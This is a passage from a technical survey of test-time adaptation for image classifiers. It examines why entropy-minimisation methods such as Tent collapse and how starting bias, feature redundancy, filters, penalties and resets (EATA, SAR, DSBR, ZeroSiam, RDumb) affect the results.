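| Stream | Network | Share labelled "bus" | Accuracy | Inequity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
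| Balanced | Always right | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| Skewed | Always right | 55% | 100% | 1.96 |
| Balanced | Mislabels half of every other class as "bus" | 55% | 55% | 1.96 |

The second and third rows have identical predicted labels and logits, so any measure that uses only these gives the same value for a perfect model and for one that is wrong almost half the time.

Forcing balance would help in the third row only if it moved the right images out of "bus". In the second row, it is certain to do harm. If the true share of class c is π(c) and a method forces each of C classes to receive an equal share of the predictions, the highest possible accuracy is

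Σ min(π(c), 1/C)

For the skewed stream, this limit is 0.10 + 9 × 0.05 = 55%, so exactly balanced predictions would lower the perfect model's accuracy by at least 45 points. For a stream with only 100 of 1,000 classes, like the one Weerasinghe and colleagues built, the limit is 10%.

Practical methods encourage balanced predictions without enforcing them, and they do less harm. Niu and colleagues added a common penalty to Tent, the diversity term from information maximisation, which favours a uniform average of the predicted probabilities in each batch. On shuffled ImageNet-C images at severity 5, it raised ViT-Base's average accuracy from 47.9% to 53.8%. Most of the gain came from shot noise, snow and frost, where Tent alone had failed. The penalty lowered accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions, by 1.1 to 3.6 points.

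Here the stream was balanced, but a batch of 64 images cannot represent 1,000 classes equally. To make the average uniform, the probabilities for each class would have to add up to 0.064 over the batch, but a single confident prediction contributes almost 1. The penalty therefore discourages confident predictions even when they are right. Niu and colleagues' alternative, which penalises inequity, is covered with the methods for preventing collapse.

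Lim and colleagues avoid some false alarms by comparing concentration with its own running average. If a camera always films a bus depot, the average is also high, so a high value is not unusual. When they combined ROID with resets triggered by this comparison, accuracy on the sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions was 49.5% for shuffled images and 49.1% when classes were correlated. But if someone moves the camera from a mixed street to a depot, concentration rises above its average just as it would at the start of a collapse.

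## The state of the model before the first update

Redundancy and inequity may rise too late in a collapse for an operator to prevent the damage. Measuring the source model on the shifted data before the first update would be more useful, because the operator could then decide whether to adapt.

### What a poor start can mean

Researchers have measured three problems a model can have on shifted data before the first update: low accuracy, high feature redundancy and strong prediction bias. These often occur together, because a severe corruption tends to cause all three.

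In numerical optimisation, "poorly conditioned" has a stricter meaning. It describes a loss that is far steeper in some directions than in others, such as (100*a*² + *b*²)/2 for parameters *a* and *b*. Under gradient descent, *a* diverges if the learning rate is above 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, *a* reaches its best value in one step, but *b* covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step. An entropy loss with this shape could make adaptation unstable or very slow even for an accurate and unbiased model. None of the studies below measures this property before the first update. Niu and colleagues plotted the loss surface of a group-normalised ResNet-50 under Tent, but only after 120 batches, just before the network collapsed.

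### Collapse from a biased start

Prediction bias has the most direct evidence. Nielen and colleagues recorded how often group-normalised ResNet-50s predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation. Two of their four examples use corrupted ImageNet photographs. In the other two, a network learned to tell tumour from normal tissue on images from one hospital and then adapted to images from another. The table shows the percentage of predictions that went to the class each network predicted most often after adaptation.

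| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

Fog probably makes many photographs look like pictures of geysers. In the last row, the network labelled 85.0% of images "normal" when only 49.6% were, so it missed at least 70% of the tumours (35.4% of all images) and its accuracy was at most 64.6%. By the same arithmetic, the network missed at least 26% of the tumours for hospital 4, and its accuracy there was at most 87.0%. The two hospitals therefore differ in starting accuracy as well as in bias, and comparing them cannot show which of the two matters.

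Nor does entropy minimisation always amplify bias. On hospital 4, it reduced the excess of "normal" predictions from 13.0 points to 2.6.

The same update can repair one shift and make another worse, as a model with one feature illustrates. Suppose normal and tumour images are equally common, with features centred on −2 and 2 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. The head labels an image "tumour" if its feature is above 0, and is 97.7% accurate. A new scanner then lowers every feature by the same amount, and the only trainable parameter is an offset β added to every feature. If the network is uncertain only about images near the boundary, those images determine the update. Each one pushes β in the direction that moves its feature away from the boundary, so β increases if more of these images are above 0 and decreases if more are below.

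| Features lowered by | Centre of tumour cluster | Labelled "normal" | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 65% | 85% | 97.7% |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 85% | 65% | 50% |

With the smaller shift, most tumours are still on the correct side of the boundary, and the update moves the rest back. With the larger one, most have crossed, and the update pushes the whole cluster further into the "normal" region. This is a simple version of the cluster merging that Nielen and colleagues blame for collapse. The outcome changes when half of the tumours have crossed and the network labels 75% of images "normal". The hospital results fit this pattern, since the network recovered from 62.8% "normal" and collapsed from 85.0%. But the 75% figure depends on equal class sizes and a shift that moves every image equally, so an operator could not use it as a threshold.

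Starting bias also seems to determine which class a network collapses into. For severity 5 corruptions on which Tent collapsed, Niu and colleagues compared the final class with the class that the unadapted network favoured, as measured by inequity. The two matched for the ResNet on shot noise, fog and elastic distortion, and for ViT-Base on shot noise and frost. With 1,000 classes, this many matches are very unlikely to be chance. On fog, the class was again the geyser (number 974 in the standard ImageNet list), although both groups may have used the same public network. On snow, ViT-Base collapsed into a different class from the one it favoured at the start. The comparison includes only cases that ended in collapse, so it does not show that inequity predicts whether a model will collapse.

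The size of the first gradients does not seem to predict collapse either. Niu and colleagues suggested that images with large gradients disrupt adaptation. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked images by their gradient norm on the unadapted network and ran adaptation separately on different parts of the ranking. The results were about the same for every part. Using only images with small gradients did not prevent collapse, and images with large gradients did no damage where adaptation otherwise worked. Nielen and colleagues conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse. The experiment does not quite prove this, because an image with a small gradient at the start may produce a large one later.

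### Redundancy and inequity before adaptation

Niu and colleagues also measured redundancy and inequity in unadapted networks, using clean ImageNet images and images with Gaussian noise at all five severities. Both rose with every increase in severity, and the rise accelerated. In ViT-Base, redundancy rose by 3.1 between severities 1 and 2 and by 97.9 between severities 4 and 5. Each value came from 50,000 images. With that many images, chance correlations would add only about 0.02, so batch size cannot explain the increase.

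Niu and colleagues present this as evidence that severe shifts damage a model's features and so make collapse more likely. But the sharp rise in ViT-Base's redundancy was on Gaussian noise, where Tent did not collapse. With one image per batch, Tent reached 42.2% accuracy on Gaussian noise at severity 5, compared with 1.0% on shot noise. High starting redundancy was therefore not enough to cause collapse.

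### Equalising the predicted classes

If starting bias causes collapse, weakening its influence on the updates should prevent it. Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), the method that Nielen and colleagues propose, gives each predicted class the same total weight in the entropy loss. For a batch of B images and K classes, it minimises

L = (1/B) Σ H(x) / (K · P(ŷ(x)))

where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction for image x, ŷ(x) is the predicted class, and P is the estimated share of predictions that go to that class. If the shares are 85% and 15%, a "normal" prediction has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and a "tumour" prediction has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Multiplying each weight by its share gives 0.5 in both cases.

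In the one-feature example, the larger weight on tumour predictions can reverse the direction of the update. Similar numbers of images lie just to the left and right of the boundary, so this weight determines the direction and moves the cluster back.

The weights take time to reach these values, because P is a running average that starts at 1/K:

P ← αP + (1 − α) × share in the current batch

With α = 0.9 and a first batch split 85 to 15, the estimate for "normal" is 0.535, and the weights are 0.93 for "normal" and 1.08 for the other class. After ten such batches, the weights are 0.69 and 1.84. A model that collapses within a few batches could therefore do so before the correction takes full effect.

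The table shows results, in per cent, for ResNets on four medical datasets, averaged over the combinations of training and test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. For two classes, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and the value does not depend on where the decision boundary lies.

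| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, source | With Tent | With DSBR | AUROC, source | AUROC, DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDSCamelyon, tissue from five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| Histopantum, tissue from four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| MammoBench, mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| GliomaMRI, three types of brain tumour | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |

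Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, which its average on the hospital images does not show. DSBR did not collapse on any pair. Nielen and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images after adaptation had finished, so a late collapse would lower the measured accuracy even if early results were good.

DSBR helped most where the source model already ranked tumour images above normal ones. On the hospital images, the source model's average AUROC was 97.0%, so many of its mistakes came from a misplaced decision boundary. It could not have ranked images this well if the two classes' features had fully merged, although some hospital pairs may have been worse than the average. On mammograms, the source model ranked images poorly, and balancing its predictions helped much less. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore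 need different remedies, depending on whether their features still separate the classes.

On shuffled ImageNet-C images at severity 5, DSBR with α = 0.99 raised the ResNet's accuracy from 31.4% to 49.7%, while Tent reached 32.2%. On fog, both methods started from the same strongly biased network. Tent collapsed, but under DSBR the bias disappeared after about 400 batches, so a strong starting bias does not always lead to collapse.

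DSBR's weights do not separate bias in the model from class imbalance in the stream. On images sorted by class, DSBR with α = 0.9 gave ViT-Base an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 39.8% for the source model and 53.0% for Tent. With α = 0.99, DSBR reached 56.2%. At α = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten batches, which contain only a few classes, so DSBR gives little weight to predictions of those classes even though they may be correct. An operator would have to choose α without knowing how long each class will last in the stream.

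### Harm on mild shifts

Other evidence seems to show the opposite, with the largest gains where starting accuracy was worst. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a wide residual network with batch normalisation on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. They used batches of 200 images and started each condition from a fresh copy of the source model. The table gives the source model's mean accuracy in per cent over the 15 corruption types, and the percentage points each method added.

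| Severity | Source model | Gain from re-estimated statistics | Gain from Tent | Gain from EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 3.47 | 3.97 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 6.99 | 7.78 | 7.05 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 11.58 | 12.63 | 11.63 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 15.74 | 17.15 | 15.84 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 23.07 | 24.93 | 23.20 |

Tent raised mean accuracy at severity 5 to 81.42%. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, it raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. Averaged over all severities, it gained 27.95 points on noise but only 5.10 on weather corruptions, where the source model was already more accurate.

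Tent lowered accuracy on six conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Re-estimation and EATA lowered accuracy on the same six and on fog at severity 2. The source model was at least 90% accurate on all seven. The losses were small. At brightness severity 1, for example, Tent lost 1.14 points and re-estimation lost 0.79, so most of Tent's loss there probably came from replacing source statistics that were already about right.

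Low starting accuracy is linked to large gains partly because the gain is calculated as adapted accuracy minus source accuracy. If a method brought every condition to 85%, a condition that started at 60% would gain 25 points and one that started at 90% would lose 5. Source accuracy would then predict the gain perfectly, even though it had no effect on accuracy after adaptation.

EATA was almost inactive. Its accuracy differed from that of re-estimation alone by 0.09 points on average, and from Tent's by 1.08 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filters that choose which images EATA learns from. One filter rejects predictions with an entropy above 0.92. Another rejects an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average from earlier images is above 0.05. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at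 right angles.

That limit could explain the inactivity by itself. If the running average is uniform over ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.1/√0.1 = 0.32, and any less confident prediction has a higher one, so the filter would reject every image. With 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction would have a similarity of only 0.03 and would pass. The result may only show that the limit does not suit ten classes, so it is weak evidence about careful filtering in general.

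Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse, even on a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions at severity 5 without a reset. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.37% the first time and 76.37% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Because no run collapsed, the study cannot show what predicts collapse.

### Why the results differ

The type of normalisation explains much of the apparent conflict. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised accuracy from 56.49% to 79.56%, and Tent's gradient steps added only 1.86 points. Entropy minimisation therefore started from a model that was already about 80% accurate. Group normalisation has no stored statistics to replace, so in the fog and hospital experiments the same kind of update acted directly on the biased source model.

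The earlier comparison on shuffled ImageNet-C images supports this explanation. Tent helped the batch-normalised ResNet-50 and harmed the group-normalised one, although the batch-normalised network started with lower accuracy. For a network with batch normalisation, accuracy or bias after the normalisation statistics are re-estimated and before the first gradient step would be a more informative measure of the starting state.

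The number of classes may also matter. With ten equally common classes, no class can receive more than ten times its share of the predictions, whereas "geyser" received more than 100 times its share under fog. However, having few classes doesn't ensure stability, since the hospital network collapsed with only two. It isn't necessary for stability either, since only one of the two ResNet-50s became unstable, and both had the same 1,000 classes.

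The studies also concern different failures. On mild corruptions, adaptation lowered an accurate model's accuracy by about a point because there was little to correct. On fog, it made a network that had started with a strong bias collapse. Counting harmed conditions gives these two results equal weight. Low starting accuracy can therefore accompany both large average gains and a higher risk of collapse, depending on how much of the error is bias that re-estimation cannot remove. Testing this directly would require running batch- and group-normalised versions of one network on the same 75 conditions.

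### What self-training theory requires

Entropy minimisation is closely related to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predicted labels. Theoretical work on self-training explains why the starting classifier matters. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) studies a linear classifier that relies partly on a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in the training data but not after the shift. An example is a stain that one hospital used mainly on tumour samples.

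According to one of its theorems, which covers a simplified setting with Gaussian data, entropy minimisation converges to the Bayes-optimal classifier (the one with the lowest possible error) if it starts from a sufficiently accurate source classifier. Under a more general theorem, entropy minimisation reduces the weight on the spurious feature to zero if the source classifier is reasonably accurate, the classes are well separated, and the data come from a mixture of sliced log-concave distributions, which have a regular shape. Without such assumptions, entropy minimisation can increase the weight on the spurious feature and so reinforce the original bias. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a similar guarantee for another linear method. That guarantee also depends on the starting point and on having enough unlabelled data.

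Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extend the theory to deep networks. They assume that images of different classes are rarely neighbours, where neighbours are images that small changes or data augmentation can bring together. They also assume expansion. For any set V that makes up at most a share a of class i, its neighbourhood N(V) satisfies

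Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

where Pᵢ is the share of the class and c is greater than 1. Under these assumptions, a new classifier that fits the predicted labels and gives neighbouring images the same label can correct many of the original mistakes.

Suppose c is 4 and the source model mislabels 10% of tumours. If a is at least 10%, the neighbourhood of the mislabelled images contains at least 40% of all tumours. At least 30% of all tumours are then correctly labelled neighbours, or at least three for every mislabelled one. If the model mislabels 70% of tumours, as it did at the second hospital, at most 30% are left to correct the mistakes. Accuracy within each class is therefore the relevant measure, and a high overall accuracy can hide low accuracy in one class.

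These theorems do not give an operator a usable threshold. Their conditions involve the true labels or the full data distribution. Also, unlike the method that Wei and colleagues analyse, Tent changes only a few parameters of an existing network and does not require neighbouring images to have the same label.

### When the features do not transfer

Balancing predictions or moving a boundary cannot help much if the features no longer distinguish the classes. In *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?*, Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with CT-CLIP and fVLM, which detect abnormalities by comparing a CT scan with text prompts. Both models were trained on scans and reports from the CT-RATE dataset, and the researchers tested them on other CT-RATE scans and on RAD-ChestCT, an external dataset. They also tested CARVE, their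 own adaptation method, which estimates how many abnormalities a scan shows, raises the probabilities of that many likely abnormalities and lowers the rest. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Model | Test scans | No adaptation | CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | CT-RATE | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| CT-CLIP | RAD-ChestCT | 49.9 | 53.3 |
| fVLM | CT-RATE | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| fVLM | RAD-ChestCT | 61.2 | 64.2 |

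On the external scans, CT-CLIP was no better than guessing, and switching to unadapted fVLM helped more than applying any of the four tested adaptation methods to CT-CLIP. CT-CLIP was the better model on the familiar CT-RATE data, so choosing a model by those results would have led to the wrong choice. The two sets of scans had similar brightness values, so Mahdizadeh and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to the learned features.

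Input preparation also affects the model's initial performance. Reducing the depth of each CT-RATE scan from 240 to 40 lowered CT-CLIP's AUROC from 71.3% to 58.8% before any adaptation. Restoring the full depth is a simpler way to fix this loss than adapting the model.

The table does not support well Mahdizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation helps most when the source model can already separate present from absent abnormalities. CARVE gained 3.0 to 3.6 points in all four cases, including the one that started at chance. For fVLM, AUROC, precision, recall, accuracy and two other measures all rose by about 5% of their original value on both datasets. These measures depend on the predictions in different ways and would not normally rise in proportion, so CARVE's gains need independent confirmation. The comparison between the two unadapted models does not depend on these gains.

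CARVE includes an optional check of the starting state that needs no labels. If the probabilities for a scan's different abnormalities are nearly equal, there is little to sharpen, so the check leaves the scan's predictions unchanged. The researchers use this check only to decide when to abstain, and do not claim that adaptation will help whenever the probabilities differ. Because the model returns to its source state after every scan, the study concerns harm and inactivity, and cannot show how a collapse builds up over a stream.

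### Separating the starting conditions

Of these studies, the one by Niu and colleagues comes closest to testing the starting conditions together. They measure redundancy and inequity in the same unadapted networks and examine which class those networks later collapse into. But both measures rise with severity, so their data cannot show whether either one predicts collapse once severity and accuracy are known. Nielen and colleagues intervene on bias during adaptation but do not vary redundancy or accuracy independently. Guha Majumdar and Saha report accuracy but measure neither redundancy nor bias.

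An experiment could separate bias from redundancy by changing only the classifier head. Adding a constant to the "geyser" logit changes how often the network predicts that class but leaves the features, and therefore their redundancy, unchanged. If Tent collapsed when the network started with many geyser predictions and succeeded when it started with few, redundancy could not explain the difference. Changing the constant would also change accuracy, so the experiment would also need to compare models with equal accuracy, one with mistakes spread over many classes and the other with mistakes concentrated in one.

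## Methods that prevent collapse, and what they show about its causes

Methods that prevent collapse also provide evidence about its cause. For example, if a network stays stable when the method ignores uncertain images, those images may contribute to collapse. But most methods change several things at once, and a method can prevent collapse without removing its cause.

### Leaving out uncertain images

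EATA grew out of a small experiment. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ranked ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 by entropy, ran Tent on only part of the ranking, and measured accuracy on all the images. Images with low entropy helped more than those with high entropy, and adding images with very high entropy lowered accuracy. EATA therefore gives each image the weight

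S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

The usual threshold E₀ is 0.4 log K, or 2.76 for 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 has no influence.

EATA's similarity filter, described in the previous section, mainly saves computation by skipping images that resemble earlier ones. At a bus depot, where most images show buses, it can select the wrong images. Once the running average of predictions leans towards "bus", the filter rejects a bus that the network classifies correctly as redundant, but a bus that the network mistakes for a car can still pass.

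Confident mistakes also pass the entropy threshold. DeYO, which Lee, Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a test of whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It destroys the shape, usually by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If it falls by less than 0.2, the prediction probably relied on colour or texture, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues compared these methods on class-sorted ImageNet-C images at severity 5, using the group-normalised ResNet-50. DeYO averaged 43.9% accuracy, EATA 31.6% and the source model 30.6%. On zoom blur, however, DeYO reached only 13.2%, below the source model's 24.9%.

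Filters also discard useful images. In Press and colleagues' experiment without the initially correct images, Tent kept most of its gain even though the average entropy of the remaining images was well above EATA's threshold. Chen and colleagues ran a harsher test at severity 5, in which each method adapted only to images that the source model had misclassified. They measured accuracy on all images and averaged it over five networks. DeYO's accuracy was 44.0% when it adapted to every image and 29.8% when it adapted only to the misclassified ones, little better than the source model's 29.0%. Their own method, ZeroSiam, uses no filter and reached 52.5% and 52.0% in the same two conditions, so wrong predictions do not make collapse inevitable.

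### Making the loss less sensitive to updates

SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, uses the same entropy threshold but gives all remaining images equal weight. It also looks for parameters at which the entropy is low and stays low after a small change:

minimise over Θ: max H(x; Θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here Θ stands for the trainable parameters, and ρ is usually 0.05. Suppose two valleys in the loss both have an entropy of 0 at the bottom. In the sharp one the loss grows as 50a², where a is the distance from the bottom, so a change of 0.05 raises it to 0.125. In the flat one it grows as 0.5a², and the same change raises it to only 0.00125. Tent has no preference between the two, while SAR favours the flat one. SAR approximates the inner maximum with one extra gradient:

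1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at Θ.
2. Move uphill to Θ′ = Θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at Θ′ and apply it to the original parameters: Θ ← Θ − η∇H(x; Θ′).

SAR also has an emergency reset, which restores the source parameters if the running average of the entropy loss falls below 0.2. The table shows how the accuracy (%) of ViT-Base at severity 5 changed as Niu and colleagues added each part of SAR.

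| Version | Class-sorted | Mixed corruptions | One image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| With entropy filter | 53.1 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| With filter and sharpness step | 54.5 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| Full SAR, including reset | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

The filter made by far the largest difference on mixed corruptions. This does not quite prove that uncertain images cause the collapse, because a filter also reduces the number of updates. On Gaussian noise with the ResNet, SAR learned from only 12,710 of 50,000 images. Dropping the same number of images at random would help separate the two effects. SAR also freezes the last normalisation layers, while standard Tent updates all of them, so the jump between the first two rows may include the effect of freezing.

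The filter alone did not always work. On class-sorted fog images, the ResNet's accuracy was 1.8% with Tent, 2.4% with the filter, and 49.3% with both the filter and the sharpness step. The last two versions used the same filter, so the gain is good evidence that sensitivity to updates matters.

Still, the sharpness step does not rule out collapse. A fully collapsed network gives nearly the same confident predictions after a small change in its parameters, so its loss is both low and flat. In a continual test on class-sorted images, with no reset between corruptions, the ResNet with SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, with 0.9% on pixelation.

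Niu and colleagues also limited the gradient norm while adapting the transformer to class-sorted shot noise. A limit of 0.1 prevented collapse but left accuracy barely above the source model's. With a limit of 1.0, the network still collapsed. Collapse may therefore not require a few enormous gradients, because many moderate steps in one direction can have the same effect. However, a norm of 1.0 may still be large for this network.

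### Regularising class centroids

SAR2, which Niu and colleagues built on SAR, adds penalties for redundancy R and inequity I:

L = S(x) H(x) + αR(C) + βI(C)

S(x) is 1 for images that pass SAR's filter and 0 for the rest, and all three terms also use the sharpness step. SAR2 averages the features of the images that receive the same predicted label, and computes R and I from the matrix C of these averages, called centroids. It does not use the individual images in a batch because if they were all buses, lowering R could push their features apart, and a single image has no correlations to measure.

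A feature bank stores one centroid per class, so that C also covers classes that are missing from the current batch. When a class i appears in the predictions, its stored centroid changes to

c̃(i) ← (1 − λ)c̃(i) + λc(i)

where c(i) is the centroid in the current batch. Niu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so the bank mostly reflects the latest batch in which the network predicted the class.

Using centroids reduces the effect of class frequencies. In the earlier example with ten classes and winning logits of 10, inequity was 1.96 on the stream with many buses, although every label was right. Over the ten centroids it is 0, because each class counts once. But it is also 0 if the stream is balanced and the network mislabels half the images in each of the other nine classes as "bus", so this bias is not penalised. The penalty does counteract a shift that affects images of all classes. If updates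 add 5 to the "bus" logit of every image, no label changes, but inequity over the centroids rises from 0 to 1.96.

The ablation below uses ViT-Base at severity 5 and gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Class-sorted | Mixed corruptions | One image per batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| With redundancy penalty | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| With inequity penalty | 63.3 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
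| With both (SAR2) | 64.6 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

Each penalty helped in every setting, and the two together did best. However, part of SAR2's gain over SAR may come from its higher learning rates, which were five times SAR's in the first two settings and ten times SAR's with one image per batch.

Varying the strength of a penalty gives cleaner evidence. On class-sorted Gaussian noise, the ResNet reached 33.1% with SAR, 34.2% with a weak redundancy penalty (α = 10) and 41.7% with the standard one (α = 1,000). If both penalized versions used the same learning rate, the penalty accounts for most of the gain. The evidence for inequity is weaker. On zoom blur with the transformer, raising the weight of the inequity penalty (β) from 5 to 200 improved accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.5%, whereas SAR reached 54.8% in the main comparison. Either a very small penalty is enough, or something else produced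 most of the improvement over SAR.

### Why a successful penalty does not identify the cause

Niu and colleagues also minimised redundancy without SAR, the feature bank or any entropy loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent for this test and for another in which they added the inequity penalty to Tent. Both tests used shuffled ImageNet-C images at severity 5.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | Redundancy only | Tent and redundancy | Tent and inequity |
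|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 43.8 | Not reported |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 25.1 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 59.3 |

The 31.5% for batch normalisation probably includes re-estimated statistics, because the source model alone reaches about 18%.

Minimising redundancy without an entropy loss raised the accuracy of the group-normalised network by 18.5 points. There was no entropy-driven collapse to prevent, so the redundancy penalty must itself be a useful training signal. When the penalty improves Tent, the gain may come as much from this signal as from preventing collapse.

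A penalty can also prevent collapse without targeting its original cause. Redundancy and inequity are both high in a collapsed network, so penalising either one raises the loss of the collapsed state, whatever first pushed the network towards it. Methods that act on different quantities can therefore reach similar accuracies. On shuffled images, the group-normalised ResNet-50 reached 49.1% with the redundancy penalty alone, 48.9% with Tent plus the inequity penalty, about 48.6% with ZeroSiam, and 49.7% with DSBR, the reweighted entropy loss of Nielen and colleagues. The success of these methods cannot show that each quantity is the main cause of collapse.

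Researchers could test whether redundancy causes collapse by raising it in a healthy network without changing its predicted labels, then running ordinary Tent. If the network collapsed more often than an untouched copy, redundancy would have a causal role.

### Repairing the starting state

One experiment by Niu and colleagues comes closer to such a test because it does not change the adaptation method. Before adaptation, they took up to six gradient steps on randomly chosen images to lower redundancy and inequity. They then ran each method on class-sorted images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, using the group-normalised ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

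| Preparatory steps | Tent | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 33.7 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 35.0 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 36.9 | 42.8 |
| 6 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

Tent used the same objective in every row, yet its accuracy rose from far below the source model's 17.9% to well above it. This is the most direct evidence that the starting state affects whether Tent collapses. DeYO, which was already stable here, gained only 2 points.

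The preparatory steps lowered both redundancy and inequity and probably raised accuracy as well, so any of the three changes could explain the benefit. The experiment also covers only one corruption and one network. Finally, the preparatory images came in random order, whereas an operator whose images arrive sorted by class might have only one class, such as buses, at the start.

### Two branches with different predictions

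ZeroSiam changes the structure of the network during adaptation. The encoder turns each image into features z, which then follow two routes:

- The target branch sends z straight to the classifier head and produces probabilities pₜ.
- The online branch first multiplies z by a trainable matrix, called the predictor, and produces probabilities pₒ.

The loss is

L = H(pₒ) + KL(pₒ ‖ pₜ) + KL(pₜ ‖ pₒ)

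The method treats pₜ as a constant when it computes the gradients. The predictor starts as the identity matrix, so the branches initially agree. As the predictor changes, the online branch can reduce its entropy faster than the target branch, but the divergence terms penalize large differences between the two branches' predictions.

Suppose both branches give "car" a probability of 0.70, for a loss of 0.61. With the target fixed, raising the online branch's probability to 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.57, but raising it to 0.95 increases the loss to 0.72, because the disagreement adds more to the loss than the lower entropy removes.

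Chen and colleagues argue that this asymmetry rules out collapsed solutions. The loss alone does not rule them out, because if both branches label every image "bus" with full confidence, the entropy and both divergences are zero, which gives the lowest possible loss. Any protection must therefore come from how the branches change during training. Chen and colleagues prove that training settles at a non-zero entropy, but only under additional assumptions.

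The experiments show that ZeroSiam helps, but they do not fully explain why. On class-sorted images at severity 5, ViT-Base reached 47.3% accuracy with Tent and 64.1% with ZeroSiam. Chen and colleagues suggest that ZeroSiam's predictor absorbs biased learning signals, and they found that it moved further from the identity on more imbalanced streams. But accuracy still reached 60.7% with a fixed random predictor close to the identity. A fixed predictor cannot absorb anything, so most of the gain must have another source.

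ZeroSiam also preserved ViT-Base's accuracy after the model adapted to images of pure random noise. Accuracy on foggy images stayed at about 72%, while with CETA, another entropy-based method, it fell from 67.3% to 27.2%.

### Holding parameters near the source

EATA also has a penalty that keeps important parameters close to their source values:

Σ ω(θᵢ)(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter θᵢ, and ω(θᵢ) is its importance. EATA estimates importance with Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared gradient of a prediction's log-probability with respect to that parameter. If two parameters with importances of 5 and 0.1 each move by 0.1, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.001, so the less important parameter remains almost free to adapt.

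Lim and colleagues tested EATA and ETA, the version without this penalty, on the long streams of the CCC benchmark. The penalty raised the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 43.2% to 49.5% on the Easy level and from 19.0% to 39.2% on Medium. Because the methods are otherwise alike, this is good evidence that moving away from the source parameters contributes to failure late in a stream. The result also fits Press and colleagues' account of drifting clusters, although the penalty restrains the parameters rather than the features.

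EATA keeps the adapted model close to the source model, which helps little when the source model is almost always wrong. On the Hard level, EATA's accuracy was 0.8%, below the source model's 1.3%.

### Resetting the model

RDumb, introduced in 2023 along with CCC, is a deliberately simple baseline. It runs ETA and resets every parameter to its source value after a fixed number of steps, usually 1,000, whether or not the model is failing. In Lim and colleagues' tests, RDumb still did far better than CoTTA and SAR at every level of CCC, and about as well as EATA on Easy and Medium.

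A fixed schedule can reset a healthy model or leave a failing one running. It also discards everything the model has learned. Lim and colleagues' Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), published in March 2026, addresses both problems. It resets when prediction concentration Cₜ exceeds its own running average C̄, and the share of layers that it resets is

r = r₀ + λ(Cₜ − C̄)

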